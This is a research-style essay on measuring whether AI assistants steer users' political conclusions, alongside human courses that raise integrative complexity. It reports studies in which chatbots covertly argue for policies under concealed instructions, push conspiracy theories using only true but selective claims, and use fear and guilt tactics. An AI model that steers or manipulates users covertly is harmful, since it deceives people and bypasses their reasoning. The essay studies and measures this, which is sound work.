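It would be deception if the assistant told her that low-paid workers are exempt from the charge when they are not. Language models also make errors like this by accident, which isn't deception in the ordinary sense but can change the user's view just as much.

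She may also have changed her mind by thinking further on her own. Perhaps the assistant only asked who would gain and who would lose, and she remembered on the way home that most of her neighbours take the bus. Even then the assistant had some influence, since asking who breathes the exhaust leads to different thoughts than asking who pays.

A survey would record the same change in all four cases, say from 30 to 60 on a 100-point scale of support. Most real conversations probably mix several of these cases.

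### Persuasion and manipulation

The usual way to distinguish good influence from bad is to separate persuasion from manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) says that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as only one form of manipulation.

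Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, and each has trouble with familiar examples:

- **Bypassing reason.** On one version, manipulation is influence that the target doesn't notice. But nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative, and they are hard to miss.
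- **Trickery.** The manipulator induces a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or misplaced attention. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello well, but peer pressure needn't trick anyone.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly without quite forcing the target. This covers peer pressure but leaves out misdirection.

Some philosophers accept either trickery or pressure as sufficient, which leaves open what the two have in common.

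Misplaced attention is probably the most relevant kind of trickery for an assistant discussing politics. On one account, people's attention is faulty when they focus too much on something less relevant to the choice. An assistant that dwells on traffic and says little about the night cleaner's pay would be manipulative if her pay deserved more space. But how much her pay matters is a large part of what the residents disagree about, so a supporter and an opponent of the charge could disagree about whether the same answer was manipulative.

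Many of these accounts also require intention, but steering does not, because a model can lean to one side without anyone meaning it to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on American survey questions before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The models mostly answered near the political centre before this training, and all three answered much like strong Democrats after it. The developers may not have intended this lean, but if it affects users, the effect is the same either way.

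The definition leaves out intent, so calling something steering is not in itself a criticism. A user who asks for the best case for the charge wants a one-sided answer and knows it is one-sided. A public health service may openly try to move people toward vaccination. Researchers can measure whether an assistant moved people toward one side, but whether doing so was justified depends on what those people knew and had agreed to, and on how well the evidence supports that side.

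### An assistant that says only true things

The hardest case for these distinctions is an assistant that never says anything false but chooses which true things to say. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a human version. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her view. She sincerely thinks these facts would mislead him, so she leaves them out and persuades him with sound arguments.

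Breakey calls this rational manipulation and sets five conditions for it. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim. She believes the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the other person might treat as important evidence against it. She deliberately withholds that information because she fears it would mislead him. Finally, he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

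Anna can say in her defence that she offered true reasons for a conclusion she honestly holds. Breakey replies that she decided which evidence Bob should weigh without his agreement. Her method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test" because it stops working once Bob knows about it.

It is sometimes acceptable to present only some of the relevant points. Breakey accepts that a persuader with little time may cover only the points she thinks strongest. People also expect one-sided arguments from barristers and salespeople and can look elsewhere for the rest. Neither excuse fits an assistant very well. Its first answer may have to be short, but a user can continue the conversation for an hour, and Breakey says the excuse of limited time no longer applies in long discussions. Most users also have no particular reason to think an assistant is acting as an advocate.

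Breakey's conditions miss a good deal of steering. They cover deliberate suppression but not emphasis, so an assistant that mentions the night cleaner last and briefly would not meet them unless someone had deliberately played her down. They also require an aim, and a model's lean may not have one.

Experiments confirm that a rule against false statements is a weak safeguard. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that argued in favour of conspiracy theories. When the model was told to use only true claims and still agreed to argue, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect of the unrestricted model. It could not invent evidence, but it could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The paper distinguishes the local truth of each claim from the global truth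 of the conclusion, and finds that local truth is a poor guide to global truth. Fact-checking an assistant sentence by sentence would therefore miss these tactics. It would also miss the effects of the order of arguments and the precision of numbers, which influence people's judgements according to older research that *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on.

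Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran something close to a sunlight test on 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, under instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what people knew about it:

| What participants saw | Rise in support (0 to 100 scale) |
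|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

So about half of the effect depended on people not having read the instructions. The AI label added little information, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Covertness makes steering stronger, but it can't be used to tell good reasons from bad ones. People may dismiss a good argument once they learn that someone designed it to persuade them, and a misleading argument may still persuade them after the warning. The lost half of the effect was therefore not necessarily manipulation, and the remaining half was not necessarily legitimate.

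### Nudging and boosting

Behavioural scientists draw a related distinction between nudges and boosts, both of which are gentler than manipulation. A nudge steers people in a particular direction while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The encyclopedia's examples include a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. A boost builds a competence. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts the two on seven points, including whether their effects are reversible. If the cafeteria moves the healthy food back to the bottom shelf, people's choices will tend to revert, but someone who has learned to read nutrition labels can still read them in another shop.

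An assistant that teaches users to look for trade-offs is attempting a boost. To find out whether it succeeds, researchers need to test what users can do later without the assistant. An assistant that consistently puts the case for the charge first is nudging users.

Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to state the risk in one form or another, and an assistant has to mention one side first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Unlike a single surgeon, an assistant's developers can also randomise which side comes first, so that across thousands of users neither side benefits from the order.

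A lesson can be both a boost and a nudge. Suppose a tutor teaches people to find trade-offs using ten exercises in which a green policy turns out to hurt the poor. Its users could become better at integration and also less favourable to green policies. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* describes boosts as empowering. That description of the tutor would be fair but incomplete, and researchers would still have to measure users' conclusions.

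### Three measures

In a basic experiment, participants write about an issue and state their stance, then either talk to an assistant or spend the same time on the issue without one, then write and state their stance again. Let *C* be a participant's IC score and *S* their stance from 0 (completely opposed) to 100 (completely in favour). Let *D* be the distance of the stance from the midpoint, |*S* − 50|. The symbol Δ stands for a group's average afterwards minus its average beforehand. The three measures are then:

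IC gain = Δ*C*(assistant) − Δ*C*(control)

Net stance shift = Δ*S*(assistant) − Δ*S*(control)

Moderation = Δ*D*(control) − Δ*D*(assistant)

The order of the groups is reversed in the last line so that a positive number means movement toward the middle.

The control group matters for all three. Writing about a topic twice may raise scores by itself. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a less extreme one next time, even when nobody has influenced them, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Both groups will show this drift, so subtracting the control group's change removes it.

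Some experimenters compare only the final stances. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between the treatment and control groups after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, on average, so this difference estimates the same net shift. But researchers need the starting stances to see which side moved, and the next example shows why that matters.

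Two invented studies each have equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and control groups whose stances don't change:

| | Supporters | Opponents | Overall average | Moderation | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 80 → 74 | 20 → 26 | 50 → 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Study B | 80 → 78 | 20 → 30 | 50 → 54 | 6 | +4 |

In study A, both sides move 6 points toward the middle, so the group's average does not change. In study B, supporters move down 2 points and opponents move up 10. The average movement toward the middle is again 6 points, but the group becomes 4 points more favourable to the charge overall. The two assistants would look identical if a researcher reported only that participants had become less extreme. If the researcher reported only the net shift, the assistant in study A would appear to have had no effect, although it moved everybody.

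The net shift also depends on the share of participants from each side. If the assistant from study A talks to a group that is 70% supporters, each side still moves by 6 points, but the overall average falls from 62 to 59.6, a net shift of 2.4 points against the charge. The assistant treats both sides as it did before, so researchers should recruit equal numbers from each side or weight the sides equally, and report each side's results separately.

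Even together, the two stance measures miss some changes. A person who goes from 60 to 40 has changed sides but is no closer to the middle. More seriously, an assistant can push different users in different directions. If it flatters everyone's existing opinion, supporters might go from 80 to 86 and opponents from 20 to 14. The net shift is then zero, and only the moderation score of −6 shows a change.

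An assistant that argues against everyone's existing opinion would instead produce a pattern like study A. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such an assistant. For eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. On an ordinary agreement scale, the movements of supporters and opponents would largely have cancelled out, so the researchers measured how far each user moved in the direction the assistant was arguing. The effect was small (0.034 standard deviations), partly because 40% of the users assigned to this assistant never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy.

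That method works when researchers know which way the assistant is pushing. Otherwise, a result like study A's is ambiguous, because the assistant may have helped both sides understand each other or may have told each side only what was wrong with its own view. The IC scores help distinguish these cases, particularly if coders report dialectical complexity separately, because a supporter who has simply absorbed the case against the charge has little reason to connect the two sides.

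### Assistants with opposite leanings

The net shift of 4 points in study B could have occurred without steering. Many opponents may have believed that the charge would apply at night, and shifted when the assistant correctly told them that it wouldn't. The arguments for the charge may be better than those against it. Or the opponents may have considered less of the issue beforehand. Organisers of Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses balanced briefings, treat shifts of this kind as legitimate.

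Comparison with a control group isn't enough to show whether the AI steered users' conclusions. If the control participants thought about the issue alone, the comparison removes the effect of thinking alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of accurate information from the effect of slant.

A better design randomly assigns people to an assistant that leans toward the charge or one that leans against it, and keeps the conversations otherwise as alike as possible. Users in both groups spend time thinking and can learn when the charge applies. Effects that both share cancel out when researchers compare the groups, so the difference in final stances comes from the assistants' leanings.

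Suppose support rises by 9 points among people who talk to the favourable assistant and by 1 point among those who talk to the unfavourable one. The 8-point gap is steering. The average rise of 5 points may come from accurate facts, further thought or a slant that both assistants share, and this comparison can't distinguish between them. If only the favourable assistant had been tested against a control group, the whole 9-point rise might have been mistaken for either steering or learning.

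Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used this design with 299 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the same model without knowing that the versions differed. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average. After talking to the liberal version, Republicans raised it by 5.0 points. Information about education budgets can hardly explain why the changes went in opposite directions depending on which version people happened to get.

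In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On the topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral version also shifted members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version shifted them no further. The neutral version may have had a hidden lean, or the facts may have favoured the liberal position. Fisher and colleagues had no group without an assistant, which would at least have shown how far people move on their own. Researchers therefore can't define zero steering as the effect of an assistant that its designers call neutral.

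People near the end of a scale also have little room to move further. Republicans who discussed conservative topics with the conservative version barely changed their views compared with those who used the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues suggest that these Republicans already agreed too strongly to agree much more. Similarly, an assistant that pushed everyone toward the charge would move opponents at 20 more easily than supporters at 95, so part of its steering would look like moderation.

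Most of these assistants leaned because researchers told them to. Aldahoul and colleagues also tested models without such instructions. They picked models whose survey answers were relatively conservative or liberal on a topic, then had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with them for three minutes at a time. They told some models to argue a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The instructed models moved people's answers toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than the uninstructed ones did. The estimated difference between the uninstructed models was close to zero.

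That is reassuring, but uninstructed conversations ended on the side of the model's measured lean only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for instructed ones. So the models may have largely kept their leanings out of the conversations. We learn more from this result about how these models behave in a short chat than about whether users would resist a slant. Velez and colleagues had evidence on that from an earlier stage of their experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was either balanced or quietly favourable. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

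Reading transcripts can't replace measuring the users. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, in conversations about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the number of people who changed their beliefs did not differ significantly between the two versions. Once an experiment has shown that an assistant steered users, transcripts are still useful for finding out how.

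### How to show that an assistant does not steer

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that an assistant is neutral. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that such a result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero, and the same data might not be surprising if the effect were fairly large. The smaller the study, the wider the range of effects that fit its data, so a careless researcher who recruits very few people can wrongly conclude that an assistant is neutral.

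Suppose an assistant shifts stances by 2 points, stances have a standard deviation of 15, and a study has 175 people in each arm. The study will find a non-significant shift about three times out of four. It would then be wrong to report that the assistant raised complexity without affecting opinions.

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes there is a meaningful shift unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the researcher sets bounds within which a shift would be too small to matter, such as −2 and +2 points. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift of −2 or lower and the other to rule out a shift of +2 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the shift lies between the bounds. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the bounds gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each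 test leaves 5% on its own side.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this test to show that the AI label made no meaningful difference. They set bounds of 3.7 points in advance. The estimated difference between the label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within those bounds.

Aldahoul and colleagues came close to showing the same for a balanced assistant. They compared people who had talked to a model instructed to present both sides with people who had no conversation. The odds of a conservative answer differed by a factor of 1.03, where 1 means no difference, and the 90% interval ran from 0.84 to 1.27. They conclude that a balanced conversation does not by itself move people. But the interval extends slightly beyond 1.25, the smallest effect they had registered as meaningful for a single group, so the result is inconclusive by that standard.

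Narrow bounds require large samples. When the true shift is zero, the approximate number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the bound divided by the standard deviation. For two one-sided tests at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance that both succeed, *z*₂ is 1.282, which allows a 10% chance of failure on each side. With a bound of 2 points and a standard deviation of 15, *d* is 0.133 and *n* comes to about 964 per arm.

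Detecting an improvement in reasoning is much cheaper. Suppose IC scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the assistant raises them by 0.3. The same formula applies, with *d* now standing for the expected gain and the values of *z* changed to 1.960 and 0.842 for an ordinary two-sided test. The answer is about 175 people per arm. (Lakens gives 176 from an exact calculation.)

So researchers need five to six times as many people to show that an assistant doesn't steer as to show that it raises complexity. A study sized only to show a rise in complexity is too small to rule out steering. With 175 people per arm, the 90% interval would run from about −2.6 to 2.6 even if the observed shift were exactly zero.

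The figure of 964 is also optimistic because it assumes a true shift of exactly zero. If an assistant moves people by 1 point, which is still within the bounds, a study needs about 2,800 people per arm for the same chance of showing that the shift is smaller than 2. The standard deviation of 15 may be optimistic too. If stances have a standard deviation of 25, adjusting for each person's starting stance would reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 15 if stances before and after correlate at 0.8. A study that didn't record starting stances would need about 2,700 people per arm.

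An easier way to pass an equivalence test is to choose wider bounds. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a bound can use the smallest effect that their sample gives them a good chance of ruling out. With 100 people per arm, that is 0.414 standard deviations, or about 6 points on this stance scale. This is sensible for exploratory psychology, but with a bound of 6 points, study B's shift would count as too small to matter. For an assistant that talks to millions of people about how to vote, researchers should base the bound on how much influence the public would tolerate, then choose a sample large enough to test it.

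## Courses and conditions that raise complexity without AI

The most sustained attempt to raise people's integrative complexity (IC) without AI comes from a group at the University of Cambridge, which designs courses to prevent extremism and sectarian conflict and scores what participants say or write on the 1 to 7 scale. These courses provide the most direct evidence on whether teaching can raise IC, but much less evidence on whether it steers people's conclusions, because the evaluations did not measure participants' stances. Several laboratory experiments did measure stances, but they tested brief changes in people's circumstances rather than courses.

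### Being Muslim Being British

Liht and Savage (2013), in *Preventing Violent Extremism through Value Complexity*, describe a three-step, 16-hour course for young British Muslims who had encountered, or might encounter, extremist arguments.

The course begins with differentiation. In each session, participants watch filmed interviews with three or four well-known Muslims who disagree, for example, about how young Muslims should live in the West. One speaker argues for an international caliphate, another argues for a separate life of personal piety, a third wants Muslims to join British society while keeping their faith, and a fourth supports jihadism.

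The next step is value pluralism, which draws on Tetlock's idea that people think hardest when two of their own important values conflict. The facilitator marks a line on the floor between two values, such as community and individualism. Participants stand where they think each speaker belongs, then where they would place themselves. The facilitator helps them find something valid in every position, even extreme ones, and encourages them to embrace at least a little of both values.

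The last step is integration, which participants practise mostly through acting. In one session, suitors try to persuade "Aisha" to marry them, while other participants play her friends, parents and religious leaders. The group then looks for a way of choosing a husband that respects both her family and her own wishes. In another session, participants compared democracy with rule under a caliphate. They could find nothing in common when they described the two in words, but when they mimed them for an imaginary visitor from Mars, they began to see similarities in how each system reaches decisions.

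Five facilitators, including youth workers and a university chaplain, ran the course for 81 people in seven groups. The participants' average age was 19. Liht and Savage recorded each group's first and last discussions, and 54 participants also wrote answers to moral dilemmas before and after the course. The study had no control group and no later follow-up.

### Group talk and individual writing

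In the discussions, the median IC score rose from 1 to 3. All seven groups improved significantly. Their averages started between 1.20 and 1.92 and finished between 2.23 and 3.36. In the written answers, the average went from 2.08 to 2.12, which is no significant gain. (The paper also gives the gain as 0.14, which doesn't match those averages and isn't significant either.)

One explanation is that the course improved what people could do together more than what they could do alone. In a group, one person mentions the parents' point of view, someone else objects, and the next speaker has both ideas to work with. A facilitator also keeps asking for more. A person writing alone has to remember to look for another perspective and then come up with it. If so, the group discussions show what participants could do with support, and only the written answers show what they could do on their own.

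But the two discussions also had different topics. In the first session, the groups debated whether a halal hamburger from McDonald's is truly Islamic. In the last, they talked about their projects and the course itself. A debate invites people to take sides, and people discussing a course on understanding other perspectives are likely to mention other perspectives. Before the course, participants' writing scored higher than their talk, so the hamburger debate may have produced unusually low starting scores.

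The recordings have other weaknesses. The researchers shuffled the passages before coding them, but a coder can easily guess the timing of a remark about how much the speaker learned from the course. The recordings also didn't identify the speakers, so a few talkative people may have supplied many of the complex passages.

The written comparison was better designed. The same people took both tests, almost all the groups received the dilemmas in a balanced order, and the coder didn't know which answers were written after the course. In one dilemma, a waiter called Husain has finally found a job that will pay for his son's Islamic school, but he may have to serve alcohol. Participants wrote what he should do and why.

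Liht and Savage suggest that this test missed a real improvement because the dilemmas were long and demanding, participants had to answer on the spot, and many scores were at the bottom of the scale. The first two reasons are plausible, but the third is weak, since people at the bottom have the most room to rise. Still, given how much individual changes varied, an average gain of more than about half a point on the written test is unlikely, while the median in the discussions rose by two points.

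A user's statements during a good conversation with an assistant are comparable to the group recordings, while a new problem the user answers alone, like Husain's dilemma, is closer to a test of capacity.

### Did participants change their conclusions?

Liht and Savage counted the values that people appealed to but didn't measure their stances. Appeals to universalism, which in practice often meant the equal worth of Muslims and non-Muslims, rose from an average of 1.0 per discussion to 9.3. Appeals to benevolence rose from 0.7 to 3.3, and appeals to stimulation, an interest in new ideas and viewpoints, from 0.5 to 8.7. Appeals to religious tradition also rose, from 3.4 to 5.0, though not significantly.

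These figures exaggerate the change. The first discussions lasted up to twenty minutes and the last ones at least twenty, so people had more time to mention values. Coders also counted appreciation of the course as a mention of the value "stimulation". In the written answers, the values did not change significantly.

In the written dilemmas, the share of classified resolutions that were compromises or collaborations, in which the writer tried to protect both the value at stake and the relationship, rose from 33% before the course to 73% after. The sample may have been tiny, since the printed percentages fit counts as low as 24 answers before and 22 after. If the change is real, participants' conclusions moved toward compromise while the complexity of their written reasoning stayed almost the same. An assistant that had this effect would be steering its users' conclusions without improving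 how they think.

Similarly, one facilitator said that the whole group began with views aligned with Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist movement that wants a caliphate, but that by the end all of them "had significantly changed their position". Liht and Savage quote this as evidence that the course works. But Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercialisation arm, quotes Savage as saying of the courses that "we never steer them toward a particular solution".

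Both statements could be true. Young people who had heard only one account of their religion's politics might well change their minds after hearing three others, even if nobody told them what to think. The remark is also just one person's impression.

But the course isn't neutral about where people end up. The facilitator encourages participants to take something from both ends of the line, which favors moderate positions. If nearly everybody starts near the same end, moderation also shifts the group's average toward the other end. The Home Office, which helped to fund the course, presumably hoped that fewer teenagers would support jihadism, and most people would be glad of that. They may be less glad if an assistant uses the same method on users who nearly all oppose the death penalty.

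### The Scottish courses

The Cambridge group then adapted its method to hostility between Protestants and Catholics. *I SEE! Scotland* (Boyd-MacMillan, Andrews Fearon and colleagues, 2016) tested a course that typically lasted sixteen hours on 104 people aged 13 to 65, including school pupils, teachers, prisoners and recovering addicts. To avoid making people defensive, the sessions covered broad topics such as life in Scotland and close relationships. Participants acted out a conflict from polarised positions and had to find an ending without a script. The facilitators asked whether that ending would really happen and what would have to change to make it believable.

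The researchers replaced the dilemmas with the older Paragraph Completion Test. Participants named the community most opposed to their own and continued a sentence that began "When I think about the Other community". Their average score rose from 1.3 to 1.84 (d = 0.7). Among the 79 participants with no apparent literacy or test-taking difficulties, it rose from 1.38 to 2.03.

This supports the suggestion that the dilemmas were too difficult to show a gain. However, the new test is also closer to what the course teaches. Someone who has spent sixteen hours thinking about opposing groups may write about them with more complexity but still see only one side of Husain's problem. The average of 1.84 is also modest, since a qualified claim can be enough to score a 2.

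In the final session, participants gave talks about what learning about integrative complexity had meant to them and how they were using it. The talks averaged 3.11. Boyd-MacMillan and colleagues present this as a second measure that agrees with the written results, but nobody gave a talk before the course, so it can't show an improvement. The talks help to explain the earlier discussions. Participants prepared them individually, so they couldn't build on each other's remarks as they would in a discussion, yet the talks scored far higher than the written paragraphs. Preparation and the subject probably both helped to raise the scores.

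The course had no control group. The follow-up consisted of two informal interviews with pupils and a member of staff, one after six months and one after 22. The interviewees described lasting improvements in confidence, relationships and schoolwork, but no one scored the pupils' complexity again. The researchers didn't measure stances on sectarian disputes such as marches.

Boyd-MacMillan (2016) also evaluated Being Muslim Being Scottish, which brought Muslims together with professionals responsible for protecting people from radicalisation. Afterwards, participants wrote with significantly greater complexity about their own group and an opposing group. They also reported more confidence in discussing sensitive topics. The listed outcomes do not include participants' stances.

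### Living Well With Difference

Living Well With Difference is a course that the Cambridge group developed with the British Red Cross for secondary schools in England. It has four two-hour sessions, which makes it half as long as the other courses, and it was tested against control groups. *Addressing Social Polarization Through Critical Thinking* (Savage, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) explains how each session works.

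In one session, pupils act out a scene from the film *Divergent*, in which the authorities divide the population into factions. They then imagine that their school is considering a ban on friendships between factions, and that schools that accept the ban will receive more money. The teacher randomly assigns pupils to argue for or against the ban. The pupils invent chants, hold a demonstration and write a manifesto, and the teacher asks them to notice how their thoughts and feelings change.

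Pupils often realise at this point that they have become loyal to a side they didn't choose. Each team then writes down the values behind its case. The pupils draw lines between values that both teams share, underline values that might be traded off, and box any that are completely different. Finally, they use a shared value to work out practical compromises. They vote for the best ideas, and both teams win sweets.

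Random assignment is a good way to avoid favouring one side, but the ending still gives more encouragement to a pupil who finds a middle way than to one who concludes that the ban is simply wrong.

*Developing cognitive complexity and value pluralism within prevention curricula* (Savage, Tutton and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the course with 199 pupils. In the main comparison, the average IC of six course groups rose from 1.51 to 2.34, while that of two control groups, which took only the tests, rose from 1.69 to 2.08. The difference between the gains was 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.85. The control groups therefore gained almost half as much as the course groups without taking the course. The evaluations of the British and Scottish courses could not detect a rise of this kind.

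The groups also varied a great deal:

| Group | Pupils who took both tests | Average IC gain |
|---|---|---|
| Course, school WA | 41 | 1.46 |
| Course, school SW | 10 | 0.95 |
| Course, school DV | 8 | 0.69 |
| Course, school HG | 10 | 0.65 |
| Course, school PL | 23 | 0.44 |
| Course, school GS | 21 | 0.39 |
| Control, WC | 18 | 0.51 |
| Control, PL | 8 | 0.06 |

One control group gained more than two of the course groups did. Much of the course's advantage comes from school WA, whose printed test statistic doesn't match its average and standard deviation. If we leave out WA and weight the other schools by number of pupils, the course groups gained 0.55 and the controls 0.37, a difference of only 0.18. The schools weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain a gap of this size.

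The facilitators' training may matter. Pupils' scores rose from 1.62 to 2.46 when their facilitators had attended a one-day workshop. The rise was smaller, from 1.23 to 1.43, and not significant when facilitators had attended a two-hour webinar. The facilitators chose their training based on when they were free, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much time they had to prepare.

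The study had no long-term follow-up and didn't measure stances. Savage and colleagues say the course aims mainly at dialectical complexity, which requires taking competing views seriously, but they report only overall IC. They also report that 35 participants scored 4 or 5, so some pupils had at least begun to integrate.

In their 2021 paper, Savage and colleagues state that each of 103 assessed courses of this kind produced significant gains. Being Muslim Being British, which they cite as support, weakens this claim because its written scores did not rise. The same paper mentions a course in Finland that had no effect. The developers conducted these evaluations themselves and have an interest in the results. According to Cambridge Enterprise, two of them set up a not-for-profit company to meet demand for the courses.

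Savage and colleagues report two failures. In Finland, the room was too small for the usual movement and acting, so discussion dominated. In Bangladesh, politicians took a different course, a 16-hour negotiation training that relied entirely on words, and their IC fell. The researchers conclude that words alone aren't enough for emotional issues. If that were true, a text chatbot would have little chance of raising IC on such issues. But the evidence is two unpublished reports on very different programmes, and either result could have other causes.

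### Answering to someone whose views you don't know

The developers of these courses argue that people can hardly fake a gain in IC, because the structure of thinking changes below conscious awareness. But telling people that they will have to explain themselves to somebody can be enough to raise their scores, even without a course.

Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, asked people to report their thoughts and attitudes on controversial social issues. Some expected to remain anonymous, and others expected to justify their attitudes to a person with liberal, conservative or unknown views. Those who knew the person's politics shifted their stated attitudes toward that person's views but thought no more deeply than the anonymous group, while those who didn't know reasoned in more complex ways. Because they couldn't just agree with the other person, they had to anticipate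 objections from several directions.

In this experiment, the same demand for justification led people either to think more complexly or to change their stance, depending on what they knew about their audience. Users who believe an assistant is liberal may therefore shift toward liberal answers even if it never argues for them. An assistant that hides its leanings might avoid this and prompt more thought, but only if users feel some need to justify themselves to it. Whether people feel accountable to software the way they do to another person is a separate question.

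*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) varied whether people had already committed themselves to a position. Those who had mostly put their effort into defending it. An assistant that begins by asking "Are you for or against?" may therefore make complex reasoning less likely. Experiment participants who have to state their stance before the conversation may also become more attached to it. A control group that answers the same questions makes the comparison fair, but the assistant may still look less effective than it would if participants had not been asked.

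Accountable people may only display complexity to avoid looking foolish. Tetlock and Kim (1987) tested this indirectly by having people read someone's answers to a personality test and predict that person's other answers. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions. Their predictions were also more accurate and their confidence better matched their accuracy, which would be hard to achieve by display alone. The task had no political stance to measure.

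Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that the benefits depend on specific conditions. People need to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They should not know the audience's views, and the audience should be well informed and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgements. If the audience only wants a particular answer, people are likely to give that answer. None of these experiments showed that people kept reasoning in a more complex way after the audience had gone.

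### Reading a complicated account first

The way information is arranged can also encourage complexity. In *Get Complicated*, Kugler and Coleman (2020) asked people who disagreed about a divisive moral issue to discuss it. Before the conversation, some read an account that presented the issue as a dispute between two sides, while others read one that presented it as a complicated problem with many connected perspectives. The second group tended to have more constructive conversations.

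This is useful because listing the arguments for and against seems the obvious way for an assistant to be balanced. Such a list is fair to both sides, but it also presents the issue as having two sides and encourages readers to pick one. A more complicated account of the congestion charge would explain that the night cleaner, the shopkeeper and the bus passenger each gain from some features of the charge and lose from others, which would give readers connections to work with as well as arguments.

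Kugler and Coleman used people's stances to match them with someone who disagreed. They were studying the quality of the conversation, so their experiment doesn't show whether the complicated account of the issue favoured one side. Writers who describe an issue as complicated still choose which complications to include. Also, people who repeat distinctions they have just read may not be able to find similar ones on another issue.

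### Being listened to

People may also reason differently when someone simply listens well. *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* (Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, 2017) reports four experiments comparing people who talked to an attentive, non-judgmental listener with people who talked to a poorer one. Those with the better listener became more aware of contradictions in their own attitudes, and their attitudes became less extreme. The researchers think that people who feel less anxious about being judged have less need to defend themselves.

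The researchers measured ambivalence, not IC, so the speakers may have felt torn without connecting the two sides. Besides making people unsure, listening also seems to clarify their attitudes. In a later experiment, students talked about issues such as a universal basic income while the researchers distracted half of the listeners with text messages. Students whose listeners weren't distracted came away with a clearer sense of their own attitudes.

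*Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between people who disagreed. Good listening again made speakers' attitudes less extreme, even though the listener's task was to understand the speaker, not to argue. An assistant that only listened could therefore still change its users' stances.

Listening can also move people in one direction. In experiments published in 2020, Itzchakov and colleagues asked people to talk about their own prejudices. Those with better listeners gained more insight into themselves, and this insight was associated with less prejudiced attitudes. The listeners didn't argue against prejudice, but the researchers chose a topic on which most people who examine their attitudes have reason to move the same way. A listening assistant would make a similar choice whenever it decided which of a user's remarks to ask about.

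## What debiasing exercises change

A debiasing exercise is meant to correct a predictable error of judgement, often in less than two hours. In political argument the most relevant error is myside bias, the tendency to find, weigh and produce arguments in ways that favour what one already believes. Many experiments study the broader confirmation bias, which also covers hypotheses that nobody is attached to, such as a guess about why a cake turned out well. Because problems like this have correct answers, researchers can check whether training improved someone's conclusion, which they can't do for most of the topics in the IC courses.

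### Measuring myside bias

The simplest measure is to ask people for arguments on both sides of an issue and take the difference between the two counts. If an opponent of a congestion charge lists five arguments against it and one for it, the difference is four. If she lists three of each after an exercise, the difference is zero.

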